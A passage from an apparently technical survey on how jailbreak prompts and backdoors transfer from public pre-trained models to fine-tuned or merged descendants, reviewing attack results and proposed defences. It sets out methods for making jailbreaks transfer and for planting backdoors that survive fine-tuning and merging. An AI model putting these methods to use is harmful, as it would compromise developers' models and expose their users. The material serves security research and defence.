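| Baichuan2-7B | 72 | 39.6 | 70.2 | 99 | 85.6 |

The standard attack's transfer rates were low, from 9.4% to 39.6%, partly because the attack was weak on the ancestor models. It succeeded on Llama-2-7B only 45% of the time, so its transfer rate from that model to its descendants could not exceed 45%. Dividing each transfer rate by the success rate on the ancestor suggests that 36% to 56% of the prompts that worked on an ancestor also worked on its descendants.

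The same calculation gives 67% to 89% for the guided attack. On Llama-2-7B, about half of this attack's advantage came from succeeding more often on the ancestor, and half came from fewer prompts failing when transferred to the descendants.

The ancestor's weights were a good substitute for the descendant's, but not better. The guided attack also outperformed the standard attack that used the descendant's own weights. But a different attack using those weights beat the guided attack on the descendants of four of the eight ancestors, and succeeded every time on DeepSeek's descendants.

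The guided attack needed few siblings, and they didn't have to share the target's task. Against one descendant of Llama-2-7B, it succeeded 59% of the time with one sibling and 67% with three. Against a programming model, it succeeded slightly more often when the siblings included no other programming model (76%) than when they included one (72%).

Attack methods developed for images worked poorly on text. Ban and Dong's approach, which targets the layers that fine-tuning changes least, transferred at average rates of 1.8% to 11.0%. Tan and colleagues could not clearly identify such layers in the descendants of Llama-2-7B.

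### How far the results extend

The guided attack worked about as well on descendants fine-tuned with low-rank adapters as on fully fine-tuned ones. Quantization changed its success rate by at most six percentage points, and further training on human preferences lowered it by 5 to 13 points.

The eight "pre-trained" models were chat models that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The models fine-tuned from them inherited those refusals, and probably the same vulnerabilities to jailbreaks. A company that starts from a model without safety training and teaches it to refuse might be less exposed to jailbreaks developed on another chat version of the same model, but the study does not test this.

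Most of the models are also old and small by current standards. Tan and colleagues tested two Llama models with 70 billion weights, and the guided attack transferred to their descendants 52% to 64% of the time. But those descendants were fine-tuned only with low-rank adapters, which in the seven-billion-weight version added trainable parameters equal to about 0.06% of the model's weights. The result is therefore weak evidence about large models whose developers update every weight.

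The success rates also include some answers of little use to an attacker. Two people reviewed 50 successful jailbreaks of a Llama-2-7B descendant and found specific, usable harmful content in 37 and only vague or incomplete content in the other 13.

### Relatives compared with unrelated models

Tan and colleagues also made prompts on each released model and tried them on descendants of the others. With the standard attack, prompts made on a target's own ancestor transferred significantly better than prompts made on unrelated models. With the guided attack, prompts from the target's own ancestor usually worked best too, but prompts from an unrelated model often succeeded more than 60% of the time. Prompts made on Qwen-7B even worked better on a descendant of DeepSeek than on a descendant of Qwen-7B.

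Attack success depended on the source model itself as well as its relation to the target. Prompts made on Llama-2-13B succeeded on unrelated targets only about 37% of the time on average, while those made on two Qwen models and Llama-3-8B succeeded much more often. An attacker who guesses the wrong ancestor may therefore still succeed if the guessed model is a good source.

The attack that most clearly transferred better to related models was a standard one made on Llama-2-7B's chat version and Vicuna-7B at once, both of which descend from the Llama-2-7B base model. Its prompts worked on descendants of the chat version 40.2% of the time on average, compared with averages of 0.6% to 21.8% on descendants of the seven other released models. The attack did not use sibling models to select prompts that survive fine-tuning, so it may have relied more on quirks of the Llama-2-7B family.

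### Predicting transfer from the ancestor

If fine-tuning preserves much of the ancestor's internal structure, the ancestor alone might be enough to predict which prompts will transfer. Tan and colleagues recorded how a released ancestor model represented each prompt internally. They trained a linear classifier on these representations, using attack results from some descendants, and then used it to predict which prompts would work on another. For Llama-2-7B, the predictions were at least about 75% accurate from roughly the fifteenth layer onward, even when the new descendant was fine-tuned for mathematics and the others were not.

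The classifier's task may have been easier than this suggests. A prompt counted as transferable only if it worked on both models. If the data included prompts that had failed on the ancestor, the classifier could have improved its score by recognising those failures, without learning anything about fine-tuning.

A classifier can predict transfer accurately without showing what causes it. Two more complex classifiers were over 80% accurate, but attacks guided by them succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time, compared with 69% for the linear one. They had evidently learned patterns that correlated with transfer but didn't cause it.

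### A secretly rearranged ancestor

Tan and colleagues propose a defence in which the developer secretly reorders the hidden units in some parts of the released model and rescales parameters in others, with matching changes elsewhere so that the model's answers stay the same. The developer then fine-tunes this rearranged version, while the attacker has only the original arrangement.

This defence reduced the guided attack's average transfer rates to between 16.4% and 33.8%. None of six existing defences brought them below 47%, and a filter for unnatural-looking text had no effect. Ordinary performance changed little with the new defence. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 28.3% to 29.3%, while the share of valid Python code in one programming test fell from 83.1% to 80.0%.

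It is not clear why the defence works. Before fine-tuning, the rearranged model has the same jailbreaks as the original. Ordinary training treats a hidden unit the same way wherever it is stored, so if the units were only reordered, fine-tuning should produce a reordered copy of the fine-tuned original, with the same jailbreaks. Rescaling can make a difference, because it alters how much a training step of a given size changes the model's behaviour.

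The effect also seems too large to be explained by hiding the arrangement alone. At best, hiding it should make the true ancestor no more useful to an attacker than an unrelated model. But prompts from unrelated models often worked on ordinary descendants more than 60% of the time, about twice the highest rate on protected ones. The defence may have made the protected models harder to jailbreak in general, which researchers could check by using the protected models' own weights to attack them.

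Tan and colleagues also tested an attacker who guesses the secret arrangement at random. The best of ten guesses gave transfer rates of 21.6% to 38.1%, depending on the model and task. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the protected weights could probably approximate the arrangement closely.

### Similarity without a shared ancestor

Related models are usually similar, so shared ancestry may affect attack transfer only because it makes models similar. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured similarity directly in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They tested 20 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

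A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A prompt's strength was its average score on the source model. The prompt counted as successful on the target model if the best of its ten answers there scored at least 0.5. This standard suits an attacker who can try several times.

Angell and colleagues compared two models by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the most similar representations in each model, then divided the number of prompts on both lists by the number of different prompts across the two. If the lists share 50 prompts, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Like centred kernel alignment, the measure doesn't depend on where a model stores its features, so two unrelated models can score highly.

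When two models were very similar, a prompt's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other. This was also true of some dissimilar pairs. The relationship between similarity and how well strength predicted success was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights. These results concern which prompts transfer, not how many, since two models can fail on the same prompts even if there are very few of them.

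Transfer also depends on the type of jailbreak. According to a later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), prompts that ask the model to play a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. The paper suggests that natural language exploits representations that many models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models.

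Angell and colleagues then made unrelated models more similar through distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. They used three student-teacher pairs, each with models from two different families, and asked the teacher only harmless questions. They also trained the student on its own refusals so that it would keep refusing.

In the pair that changed most, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. On average, the two models' lists of 100 nearest prompts shared about 59 prompts, up from about 44. Jailbreaks that worked on the student, both existing prompts and new ones made specifically for it, also became more successful on the teacher.

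This is better evidence than a correlation, but part of the effect could come from how the study selected prompts. It counted only prompts that were strong on the student, and distillation changed which prompts those were. If the student became harder to jailbreak, the remaining prompts might have worked better on any target. Testing them on a third model, unrelated to the teacher, would show whether the improvement was specific to the teacher.

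### Whether ancestry adds anything

Neither study separates the effect of ancestry from that of similarity. Tan and colleagues compared related models with unrelated ones but did not check whether attacks would have transferred as well between unrelated models that were equally similar. Angell and colleagues measured similarity but plotted all their model pairs together. A few of those pairs, such as Gemma and Gemma 1.1 at the same size, probably share a pre-trained model. A fair test would compare pairs with the same similarity score, some with a shared ancestor and some without.

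For ordinary text prompts, the evidence so far fits the simpler view that shared ancestry helps attacks transfer because it makes models similar. Distillation can have some of the same effect, as experiments on copied BERT services suggested in 2021. But a public ancestor gives the attacker a similar model without querying the target, while distillation requires tens of thousands of queries (Angell and colleagues used 52,000), which a service might notice.

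A shared pre-trained model probably matters more for attacks that depend on where a model stores its features, such as the soft prompts that Gupta and colleagues tested.

### Image attacks on vision-language models

Image jailbreaks transfer much less readily. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 models that answer questions about images, looking for a single image that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests. They always found one for the model they attacked, but it had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same language model or image encoder. Optimizing the image against eight models at once didn't help either.

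Schaeffer and colleagues then tried much more similar models, which shared an image encoder, a language model and the initial weights of the connector that joins them. A separate language model scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

- When the target had trained on the same data plus one or two further datasets, the image partly transferred. The score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.
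- When the target was a later version of the attacked model, transfer weakened as training continued. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% or so without an attack.
- When the target had first trained its connector alone and only then trained the connector and language model together, the image did not transfer at all. The attacked model had trained both together from the start.

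The last result is especially relevant to shared ancestry because the two models started from identical weights in every part, yet a difference in training order was enough to stop the attack. The 2026 version of Gupta and colleagues' *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* likewise attributes failed transfer to the connectors, which translate images differently in each model, whereas text enters through a shared set of tokens.

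Attacks transferred better when they were made using several close relatives of the target. When Schaeffer and colleagues made an attack image using eight very similar models, it worked almost as well on a ninth as on the eight. The exception was again the model whose connector was trained first. An attacker would rarely have eight such close relatives of a company's private model, but someone who had the original pre-trained model and a good guess about the training data could make them.

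Schaeffer and colleagues stress that transferable image jailbreaks may still be possible. Each of their images also had to work for many different requests, which is harder than finding an image that works for one.

### Brand names and true ancestors

Studies often group models by brand, but two models with the same brand may have no weights in common, because developers usually pre-train each size separately or train the smaller ones to imitate a larger one. In Tan and colleagues' two-model test, prompts produced with Llama-2-7B models had a 0.6% transfer rate on descendants of Llama-2-13B, which has different pre-trained weights. The shared brand gave the attacker no visible advantage, though the low rate may partly reflect the targets themselves. The standard attack did worse on Llama-2-13B's descendants than on any others, even when it used their own weights.

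Models with the same brand name can also come from different pre-trained models. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) lists three Dolphin models as one family, although their names show that one comes from Mistral, one from Llama and one from Mixtral. It lists Zephyr-7B and OpenChat-3.5 as separate families, although both descend from Mistral-7B.

Wu and colleagues made jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B and tried them on 45 other models. Their transfer success rate is the share of all attacks that work on the target, whether or not they worked on the source. The average rate across two versions of the attack was 47.6% for the ten other Qwen models and 46.1% for the 26 open-weight models from other families. On these figures, belonging to the same family made almost no difference.

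Accounting for how easy each model was to jailbreak beforehand changes the comparison. Before they were adjusted to Qwen2.5-14B, the same prompts worked 15.9% of the time on the Qwen models and 24.4% on the others. Adjusting them therefore raised the success rate by about 32 percentage points on the Qwen models and 22 on the others. The median increases show a similar gap, 29 points against 21, so a few extreme models don't explain the difference.

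This advantage can't come from fine-tuning the same pre-trained weights, because none of the ten Qwen targets is the same size as Qwen2.5-14B. Similar training data or tokenization might explain it. The advantage was also unreliable, since the largest gain, from 10.2% to 67.7%, was on OpenChat-3.6-8B, which is not a Qwen model. Wu and colleagues warn that they did not isolate the effect of family similarity.

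Models fine-tuned from the same base model didn't always respond alike to attacks developed on other models. The Dolphin version of Mixtral complied with 58.9% of the transferred attacks, compared with 33.4% for Mistral's own chat version. The two were fine-tuned differently, and the Dolphin model was already easier to jailbreak with the original prompts.

Wu and colleagues' results also complicate the finding that stronger jailbreaks transfer better. Of the two versions of their attack, one succeeded on Qwen2.5-14B 71.6% of the time and the other 48.4%, but the weaker version transferred better to all 45 targets. Angell and colleagues compared prompts within a fixed collection, whereas Wu and colleagues tuned theirs to one model. The stronger version may have become too specific to that model.

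The same experiment would need to include targets fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B itself to measure how much inherited weights affect transfer. Comparing those targets with the other Qwen models would separate this effect from that of belonging to the Qwen family.

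## Backdoors inherited from a poisoned ancestor

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a public pre-trained model must plan for fine-tuning by a developer who chooses the task, data and settings, and usually keeps them private. After fine-tuning, the trigger must still work, and the model must handle ordinary inputs well enough for the developer to keep it.

In experiments, fine-tuning has nearly eliminated some inherited backdoors and barely weakened others, although Guo and colleagues state in their survey that fine-tuning cannot remove them.

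### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning on clean data lowers the loss on the developer's task and affects a backdoor only as a side effect. Let F(w) be the developer's loss for a model with weights w. Let P(w) be the backdoor's loss, which is low when inputs containing the trigger get the answer the attacker wants. A basic training step moves the weights from w to w − η∇F(w), where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, it changes the backdoor's loss by about

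−η · (∇P(w) · ∇F(w)).

If the two gradients conflict, the product in brackets is negative and the backdoor's loss rises. If they are perpendicular, the loss stays almost the same, and if they agree, it falls, which means clean training strengthens the backdoor. For example, let η be 0.1 and ∇P be (2, 0). A task gradient of (−1, 3) raises the backdoor's loss by 0.2, (0, 3) does not change it, and (1, 3) lowers it by 0.2.

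Clean data may conflict little with the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. In a language model, a training example produces a gradient only for the embeddings of the tokens it contains. If the trigger is a rare word that never occurs in the developer's data, its embedding stays almost exactly as the attacker left it. However, fine-tuning does change the layers above, which all tokens share.

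Over many steps, curvature matters too. An attacker normally trains the backdoor until P is near a minimum, where its slope is close to zero. If fine-tuning then moves the weights a distance d in a direction where P has curvature c, P rises by about ½cd². A move of 0.2 raises P by 2 in a steep direction with a curvature of 100, but by only 0.0002 in a flat direction with a curvature of 0.01. A backdoor can therefore survive a long move if the weights move mostly in directions where P is flat.

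For inherited backdoors, the relevant landscape is the backdoor's own loss as a function of the model's weights. Studies of basins usually measure loss on ordinary inputs, so two models could share a basin by that measure even if only one still has the backdoor.

The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect, because researchers usually measure how often a trigger still works after fine-tuning rather than the slope or curvature of P.

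### Backdoors for a known task

The formula for a single step comes from Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. They assumed that the attacker knows roughly what the developer will do, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and has either the developer's data or a similar public dataset. Their attack, RIPPLe, chooses weights that minimise

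P(w) + λ · max(0, −∇P(w) · ∇F(w)),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is a penalty that applies only when the gradients conflict, so the attacker looks for a backdoor that the first step of clean training would not damage. A stronger version also replaces the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of words that already suggest the desired answer, such as "great" and "amazing".

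Kurita and colleagues tested the attack on BERT by measuring the flip rate, the share of inputs from the other class that the descendant assigns to the attacker's class once the trigger is present. With a learning rate of 0.00002, the stronger version flipped all negative film reviews and at least 96.7% of toxic comments. It flipped only 57.8% of spam emails, even when the attacker had the developer's data. Kurita and colleagues suggest that a trigger cannot easily outweigh the obvious clues in spam. Ordinary company names also worked as triggers for film reviews, with a flip rate of 100%.

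More aggressive fine-tuning weakened the backdoors. The table shows flip rates on film reviews with a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of eight examples. A clean model's flip rate was 6.3% because it makes some mistakes anyway.

| Data used to plant the backdoor | Poisoned examples only | With the gradient penalty | With the penalty and a replaced embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own data | 39.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
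| IMDb reviews | 10.3% | 29.6% | 52.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 25.5% | 14.3% | 50.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 14.7% | 10.3% | 55.8% |

The gradient penalty alone made the backdoor more durable in two cases and less durable in the other two. These results only weakly support the most explicit landscape argument in the literature. One likely reason is that the attacker computes the penalty at the ancestor's weights, where fine-tuning starts. Fine-tuning then takes about 25,000 steps (three passes through this dataset's roughly 67,000 training examples in batches of eight), during which the gradients can change a great deal.

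Replacing the embedding helped much more. It gave flip rates of 29.0% to 57.2% with ordinary poisoned examples and no penalty. The full method did better in three of the four cases and slightly worse with Amazon reviews.

The learning rate had the largest effect of the settings that Kurita and colleagues varied. Raising it to 0.00005 reduced the flip rate from 100% to 65.0% and accuracy on clean reviews from 92.3% to 90.1%. Using smaller batches, a different optimiser or weight decay left the flip rate at 99.7% or more. A higher learning rate generally moves the weights further, so the drop in flip rate fits the local model. Planting the backdoor with the same higher learning rate and smaller batches did not make it more durable, so the drop was not simply due to a mismatch between the planting and fine-tuning settings.

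### Planting the backdoor in early layers

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, proposed that backdoors fade during fine-tuning because they sit mostly in a model's top layers, which change most. An ordinary poisoning loss is computed only from the model's final output. Li and colleagues computed theirs from the output of every layer, so that the early layers also learned to respond to the trigger.

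They then fine-tuned BERT on film reviews with a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the lower rate in Kurita and colleagues' experiments. The new backdoor's flip rate was 56.5%, compared with 18.0% for the gradient penalty, 12.0% for ordinary poisoning and 8.9% for a clean model. The comparison left out the embedding replacement, which had done most to make the earlier attack durable. The new backdoor also lowered accuracy on clean reviews from 92.5% to 89.5%, which a developer might notice.

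The backdoor was much weaker in long texts. When Li and colleagues planted it using short reviews and fine-tuned the model on reviews averaging 230 words, a single trigger flipped the model's prediction for 15.0% of them, not far above the clean model's 8.6%. With ten triggers in each review, the rate rose to 55.7%.

To find where the backdoor survived, the team gave descendants pairs of texts that differed only in whether they contained the trigger or another rare token. The early layers still represented the two texts differently, and the trigger's effect faded only in the top few layers. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes mainly the top layers, but they measured the models' representations, not how much each layer's weights had changed.

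Ban and Dong found that fine-tuning changed the early layers of image models least, but Tan and colleagues could not clearly identify stable layers in the descendants of Llama-2-7B. Planting a backdoor in early layers may therefore be less useful against large language models than it was against BERT.

### Backdoors for unknown tasks

An attacker who publishes a general-purpose model can't know whether developers will use it to detect spam or sort complaints. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack, NeuBA, that ties triggers to internal representations instead of labels. It trains the ancestor to give every input that contains a certain trigger the same representation v, whatever else the input contains. When a developer adds a classifier that turns representations into labels, every input with the trigger gets the same label, as long as v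 survives fine-tuning.

The attacker can't tell in advance which label that will be. A linear classifier computes its scores as Wv + b and chooses the label with the highest score. The attacker knows v, but the developer later sets W and b at random and trains them on the representations of ordinary inputs, and v may be unlike any of those.

For example, suppose every ordinary review has a representation (s, 0), where s is positive for favourable reviews. The classifier scores a representation (s, t) as a·s + c·t and answers "favourable" if the score is positive. Training makes a positive, but the loss doesn't depend on c because t is always zero in the data. If the planted representation is (0, 5), its score is 5c, so the answer depends on the sign of c's random initial value. In NeuBA's experiments, the label that a trigger produced also varied with the random seed for fine-tuning.

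Zhang and colleagues therefore planted six triggers with very different representations, hoping to get at least one trigger for each label. After full fine-tuning on three two-label text tasks, success rates were 91.9% to 100% for BERT and 96.7% to 100% for RoBERTa. They were 100% for two image models on three further tasks. These figures use the best result for each label, so they don't describe a typical trigger.

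Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, retested the backdoored BERT model released with NeuBA. One trigger worked 98.7% of the time, but the other five worked only 6.5% to 29.8% of the time, and the average across all six was 31.0%. These results are compatible with the original NeuBA results. An attacker who can send test queries to the finished service can find the trigger that works, but one who has to choose a trigger without testing should expect a success rate closer to the average.

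When Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a trigger's rarity, triggers that appeared in the fine-tuning data worked much less often than others, with an average success rate below 20% on the email dataset. Triggers whose embeddings were least like those of words in the data survived best. These results are some of the best support for the local model, because clean examples that contain the trigger should directly counteract the backdoor. Higher learning rates also weakened NeuBA.

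### Trying to reach every label

Shen and colleagues' own attack also ties triggers to fixed representations, but trains the backdoored model alongside a frozen clean copy. The model is trained to match all of the copy's representations, except that when the text contains a trigger, the representation that classifiers normally use must match the one tied to that trigger. In the same retest, the attack's triggers worked 78.3% of the time on average.

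Shen and colleagues planted opposite representations, v and −v, to make their triggers reach different labels. Suppose a two-label classifier chooses by the sign of its score, Wx + b, where x is the representation. If Wv is 3 and b is 0.5, the scores are 3.5 and −2.5, so the two triggers produce different labels. But if b is 4, the scores are 7 and 1, and both triggers produce the same label.

Reaching every label is harder when a task has more of them. Eight triggers reached an average of 95% and 90% of the labels in two four-label tasks, but 67.8% in a nine-label task, where they could have reached at most eight labels. Sixteen triggers raised this to 82%. The attacker still can't tell which trigger produces which label until the developer has trained the classifier.

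Long texts again made the attack harder. Shen and colleagues counted how many copies of a trigger they had to insert to change the label. Film reviews averaging 299 words needed 1.5 copies, and emails needed five or six. With the method of Kurita and colleagues, using a backdoor planted with short film reviews, the same reviews needed 4.0 copies and the emails about nine. These descendants were fine-tuned on only 8,000 examples each, so a developer with much more data might weaken the backdoor further.

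Shen and colleagues uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face, a public repository, and reported it to Hugging Face, which confirmed the threat.

### A backdoor that clean data may reinforce

If the backdoor's gradient aligns with the task's, fine-tuning should strengthen the backdoor. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces TransTroj, an attack on image models that may benefit from this. The attacker picks a class that developers are likely to use, such as sunflowers, and downloads ten pictures of it. The attacker then finds a faint pattern that, when added to any picture, makes the clean ancestor represent that picture much as it represents sunflowers, and trains the ancestor to make the match closer. A developer whose data include sunflowers will train the descendant to keep recognising them, which may also preserve its response to the pattern.

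Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned the poisoned models on six image datasets for 20 passes through the data. They compared TransTroj with NeuBA and with BadEncoder, an earlier attack that ties a fixed, hand-made patch to a target class. The table gives the range of success rates across the six datasets. The success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger that get the target label.

| Ancestor | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
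|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.0–81.3% | 2.9–13.7% | 98.7–100% |
| VGG-11 | 3.8–75.1% | 48.7–63.9% | 91.5–100% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1–0.4% | 56.3–82.0% | 99.4–100% |

TransTroj's success rate also changed little during fine-tuning. On a dataset of 101 kinds of object, it was 99.7% after the first pass through the data and 98.7% after the twentieth. NeuBA's success rate on a larger dataset fell from 97.3% after two passes to 46.3% after twelve.

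NeuBA's poor results on ResNet-18 are likely due to the network's batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics from the data. In their own study, Zhang and colleagues found that all of NeuBA's triggers tended to produce the same label in image models with batch normalisation, so an attacker who wanted a different label had no trigger for it.

Much of TransTroj's durability comes from its optimised trigger. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a hand-made patch and changed nothing else, the attack's success rates on three datasets were 68.8%, 10.9% and 6.3%, compared with at least 98.7% for the optimised trigger.

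TransTroj's trigger is a faint pattern optimised on a clean ancestor, which makes it an adversarial perturbation even without poisoning. Zhang, Sang and colleagues found that such patterns can harm fine-tuned descendants of an unpoisoned model. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the trigger fools descendants of the clean ancestor, so some of TransTroj's success may come from a natural weakness that the descendants would have inherited anyway.

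The attacker also has to guess a class that the developer's task will include. Wang and colleagues call the attack task-agnostic because one poisoned model worked on several datasets, but each dataset had to include the target class. An X-ray classifier, for example, would have no "sunflower" label for the trigger to produce.

### How much of the ancestor the developer retrains

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks and defences for image classifiers, provides early evidence on how fine-tuning choices affect backdoors. It compares five backdoor attacks when the developer leaves the model unchanged, trains only a new classifier on top, or trains every layer.

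| Attack | How it works | No fine-tuning | Classifier only | Every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Trains on pictures with a fixed trigger | 72.4% | 72.3% | 30.4% |
| TrojanNN | Designs the trigger to activate rarely used units | 91.5% | 89.6% | 27.1% |
| Reflection Backdoor | Disguises the trigger as a reflection | 79.2% | 77.0% | 12.4% |
| Latent Backdoor | Ties the trigger to the target class's average representation | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.3% |
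| IMC | Optimises the trigger and the model together | 100.0% | 99.9% | 88.7% |

Training only the classifier barely affected any of the attacks, as expected when the poisoned layers stay frozen. Training every layer reduced the first three to 30.4% or less, but the last two remained effective.

In this test, the developer fine-tuned on the same dataset the attacker had used. Pang and colleagues also planted backdoors using ten ImageNet classes and a more visible trigger, then tested them after transferring the models to CIFAR-10. BadNet now did best, at 77.0%. TrojanNN fell to 26.9%, IMC to 14.3% and Reflection Backdoor to 11.0%. Latent Backdoor, which had survived full fine-tuning best, fell to 10.0%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

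Pang and colleagues suggest that the stronger attacks fitted the original data too closely. A backdoor that survives long training on familiar data may still disappear when the data change. An attacker who poisons a general-purpose model usually has to deal with both long training and a change of data.

### From classification to detection and segmentation

Some developers use an image classifier as the backbone of an object detector, which draws labelled boxes around the objects in a picture, or a segmentation model, which also marks the pixels that belong to each object. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a backdoor planted in a classifier would work in models built on it.

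Most backdoor attacks add a trigger to ordinary photographs during training, so the model partly learns to rely on the combination of trigger and background. But an object detector has to label the trigger itself, so Liu and colleagues made a patch with the texture of the target class, such as a banana, and trained the ancestor on pictures of it against a plain white background. These pictures made up 0.1% of the training set. The attack succeeded if the descendant reported the target class where the patch was.

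On COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, success rates for four target classes were 86.6% to 99.0% for detection and 88.9% to 99.6% for segmentation. Seven older attacks never exceeded 6.9%. In a separate detection test on ImageNet pictures, the success rate was 88.2% when the team placed the patch on the plain background during training and 20.4% when they placed it on ordinary photographs.

These results came from descendants with frozen backbones. When Liu and colleagues also trained the backbone for six passes, keeping only the first two of its five stages frozen, the 88.2% figure fell below 20%. The earlier results therefore apply to developers who reuse a backbone unchanged, and they are poor evidence that the backdoor survives full fine-tuning.

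The attack was also less effective in other settings. Success rates were 52.9% and 55.6% for detectors built on two larger vision models, and 10% to 12% for systems that locate cars in three dimensions. A detector built on a clean version of the smaller of those two models reported the target 0.7% of the time, so most of the 52.9% came from the poisoning rather than from the patch's resemblance to a banana.

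### Chatbots and repeated fine-tuning

These experiments followed backdoors through one round of fine-tuning, in classifiers and detectors much smaller than the leading chatbots. Zhang and colleagues noted that chatbots needed separate study. Under the local model, the results for chatbots could differ in several ways.

Attackers may find it easier to control what a chatbot does than what a classifier does. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot usually keeps the ancestor's output layer instead of adding a randomly initialised classifier. An attacker can therefore tie a trigger to particular words without having to guess which label a planted representation will produce.

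Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of requests and good answers, and its effect on a backdoor is harder to predict. The datasets cover many subjects, so they are more likely to contain the trigger or similar words, and the presence of such words in the training data weakened NeuBA. Preference training, which rewards the answers that people prefer, might leave a backdoor intact if the trigger never appears. But if the training discourages the hidden behaviour, such as giving harmful answers, its gradients may conflict with the backdoor even without the trigger.

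Repeated fine-tuning should usually make a backdoor less likely to survive. The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 has five generations, and the original publisher doesn't control most of the training in such a tree. Suppose each of five rounds moves the weights the same distance in a direction where P is equally curved. The backdoor's loss then rises five times as much as after one round if the directions are perpendicular, and 25 times as much if they are the same, because the rise is proportional to the square of the distance from the starting point. If every round moves the weights only in flat directions, the backdoor could survive all of them.

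### What inheritance requires

A fine-tuned model inherits a backdoor if it keeps the part of the ancestor that responds to the trigger. The same trigger could therefore work on two models fine-tuned from that ancestor, even if they had changed so much in other respects that no ordinary adversarial example transferred between them. Fine-tuning could also erase the backdoor from both models while they still responded alike to altered images.

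The survey's label "portrait" therefore suits these attacks. Guo and colleagues also label three of the seven backdoors "landscape", but this adds little. A trigger that works on several siblings meets their definition of landscape transferability, since an attack on one model also works on another, but the siblings respond to it because each inherited the backdoor separately.

When an attacker ties the trigger to a representation, sibling models may respond to it differently. The same trigger could make one spam filter block every message that contains it and make a sibling let them all through. An attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned ancestor can check whether the trigger survives that training, but may not learn which label it will produce in a company's model.

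## Backdoors and traits that pass between siblings

A backdoor in one fine-tuned model can spread to its siblings even if the pre-trained model they share is clean. This can happen when a developer merges the poisoned model's weights with those of other models or uses its outputs to train another one.

### Merging weights

Model merging combines several fine-tuned models into one without further training. For example, a developer can merge a model that recognises traffic signs with one that recognises pets to get a single model that does both. Let w₀ be the ancestor's weights and dᵢ = wᵢ − w₀ the change that fine-tuning made in descendant i. The merged model's weights are

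w = w₀ + λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λₙdₙ.

The coefficients λ set how much of each change the merged model keeps. A plain average of n models sets each coefficient to 1/n, and a popular method called task arithmetic sets each to 0.3. The merged model usually works because siblings share the same hidden units and are often linearly mode connected.

Suppose model 1 comes from an attacker. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) splits the attacker's change into a part c, which serves the model's official task, and a part b, which encodes the backdoor. The merged model then contains λ₁b, a weakened copy of the backdoor.

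Weakening a backdoor can disable it completely. Suppose the correct label for a picture leads the attacker's label by 3 points, and b adds 8 points to the attacker's label when the trigger is present, so the trigger works in the attacker's own model. If its effect shrinks in proportion to the coefficient, the trigger adds only 2.4 points at a coefficient of 0.3 and 0.8 points in an average of ten models. The correct label still scores higher in both cases, although part of the backdoor remains in the weights.

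Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found in *BadMerging* that ordinary backdoors do fade in this way. They used each of five algorithms to merge six image classifiers, all fine-tuned from the same CLIP model for different tasks. One classifier came from the attacker, and the trigger was a patch covering 1% of the picture. The table gives the share of pictures with the trigger that received the attacker's label, with ranges covering the five algorithms.

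| Attack | Attacker's model before merging | Merged, attacker supplies a CIFAR-100 model | Merged, attacker supplies an ImageNet-100 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 100% | 1.2–5.0% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Dynamic Backdoor (patch optimised during training) | 100% | 5.4–28.3% | 3.2–25.1% |
| Patch optimised on the ancestor, no poisoning | 0.5% and 5.8% | 11.5–52.3% | 24.2–51.1% |
| BadMerging | 100% | 96.7–99.5% | 99.8–100.0% |

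### Triggers that already work on the ancestor

BadMerging survives merging because its trigger doesn't depend entirely on the attacker's weights. The attacker first finds a patch that pushes the clean pre-trained model towards the chosen label, then fine-tunes a copy of that model to respond to the patch more strongly. The patch therefore has some effect even if the merged model keeps none of the attacker's changes.

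To cover the coefficients in between, Zhang and colleagues trained the backdoor on mixtures of the ancestor's and the poisoned model's features. Zhou and colleagues found cross-task linearity between siblings, which helps explain why mixing features can substitute for mixing weights.

Without any poisoning, the patch fooled the attacker's own CIFAR-100 model only 0.5% of the time but fooled the merged models 11.5% to 52.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues note that it worked best with the two merging algorithms that left the model closest to the ancestor. Merging can therefore bring back a weakness that fine-tuning had almost removed.

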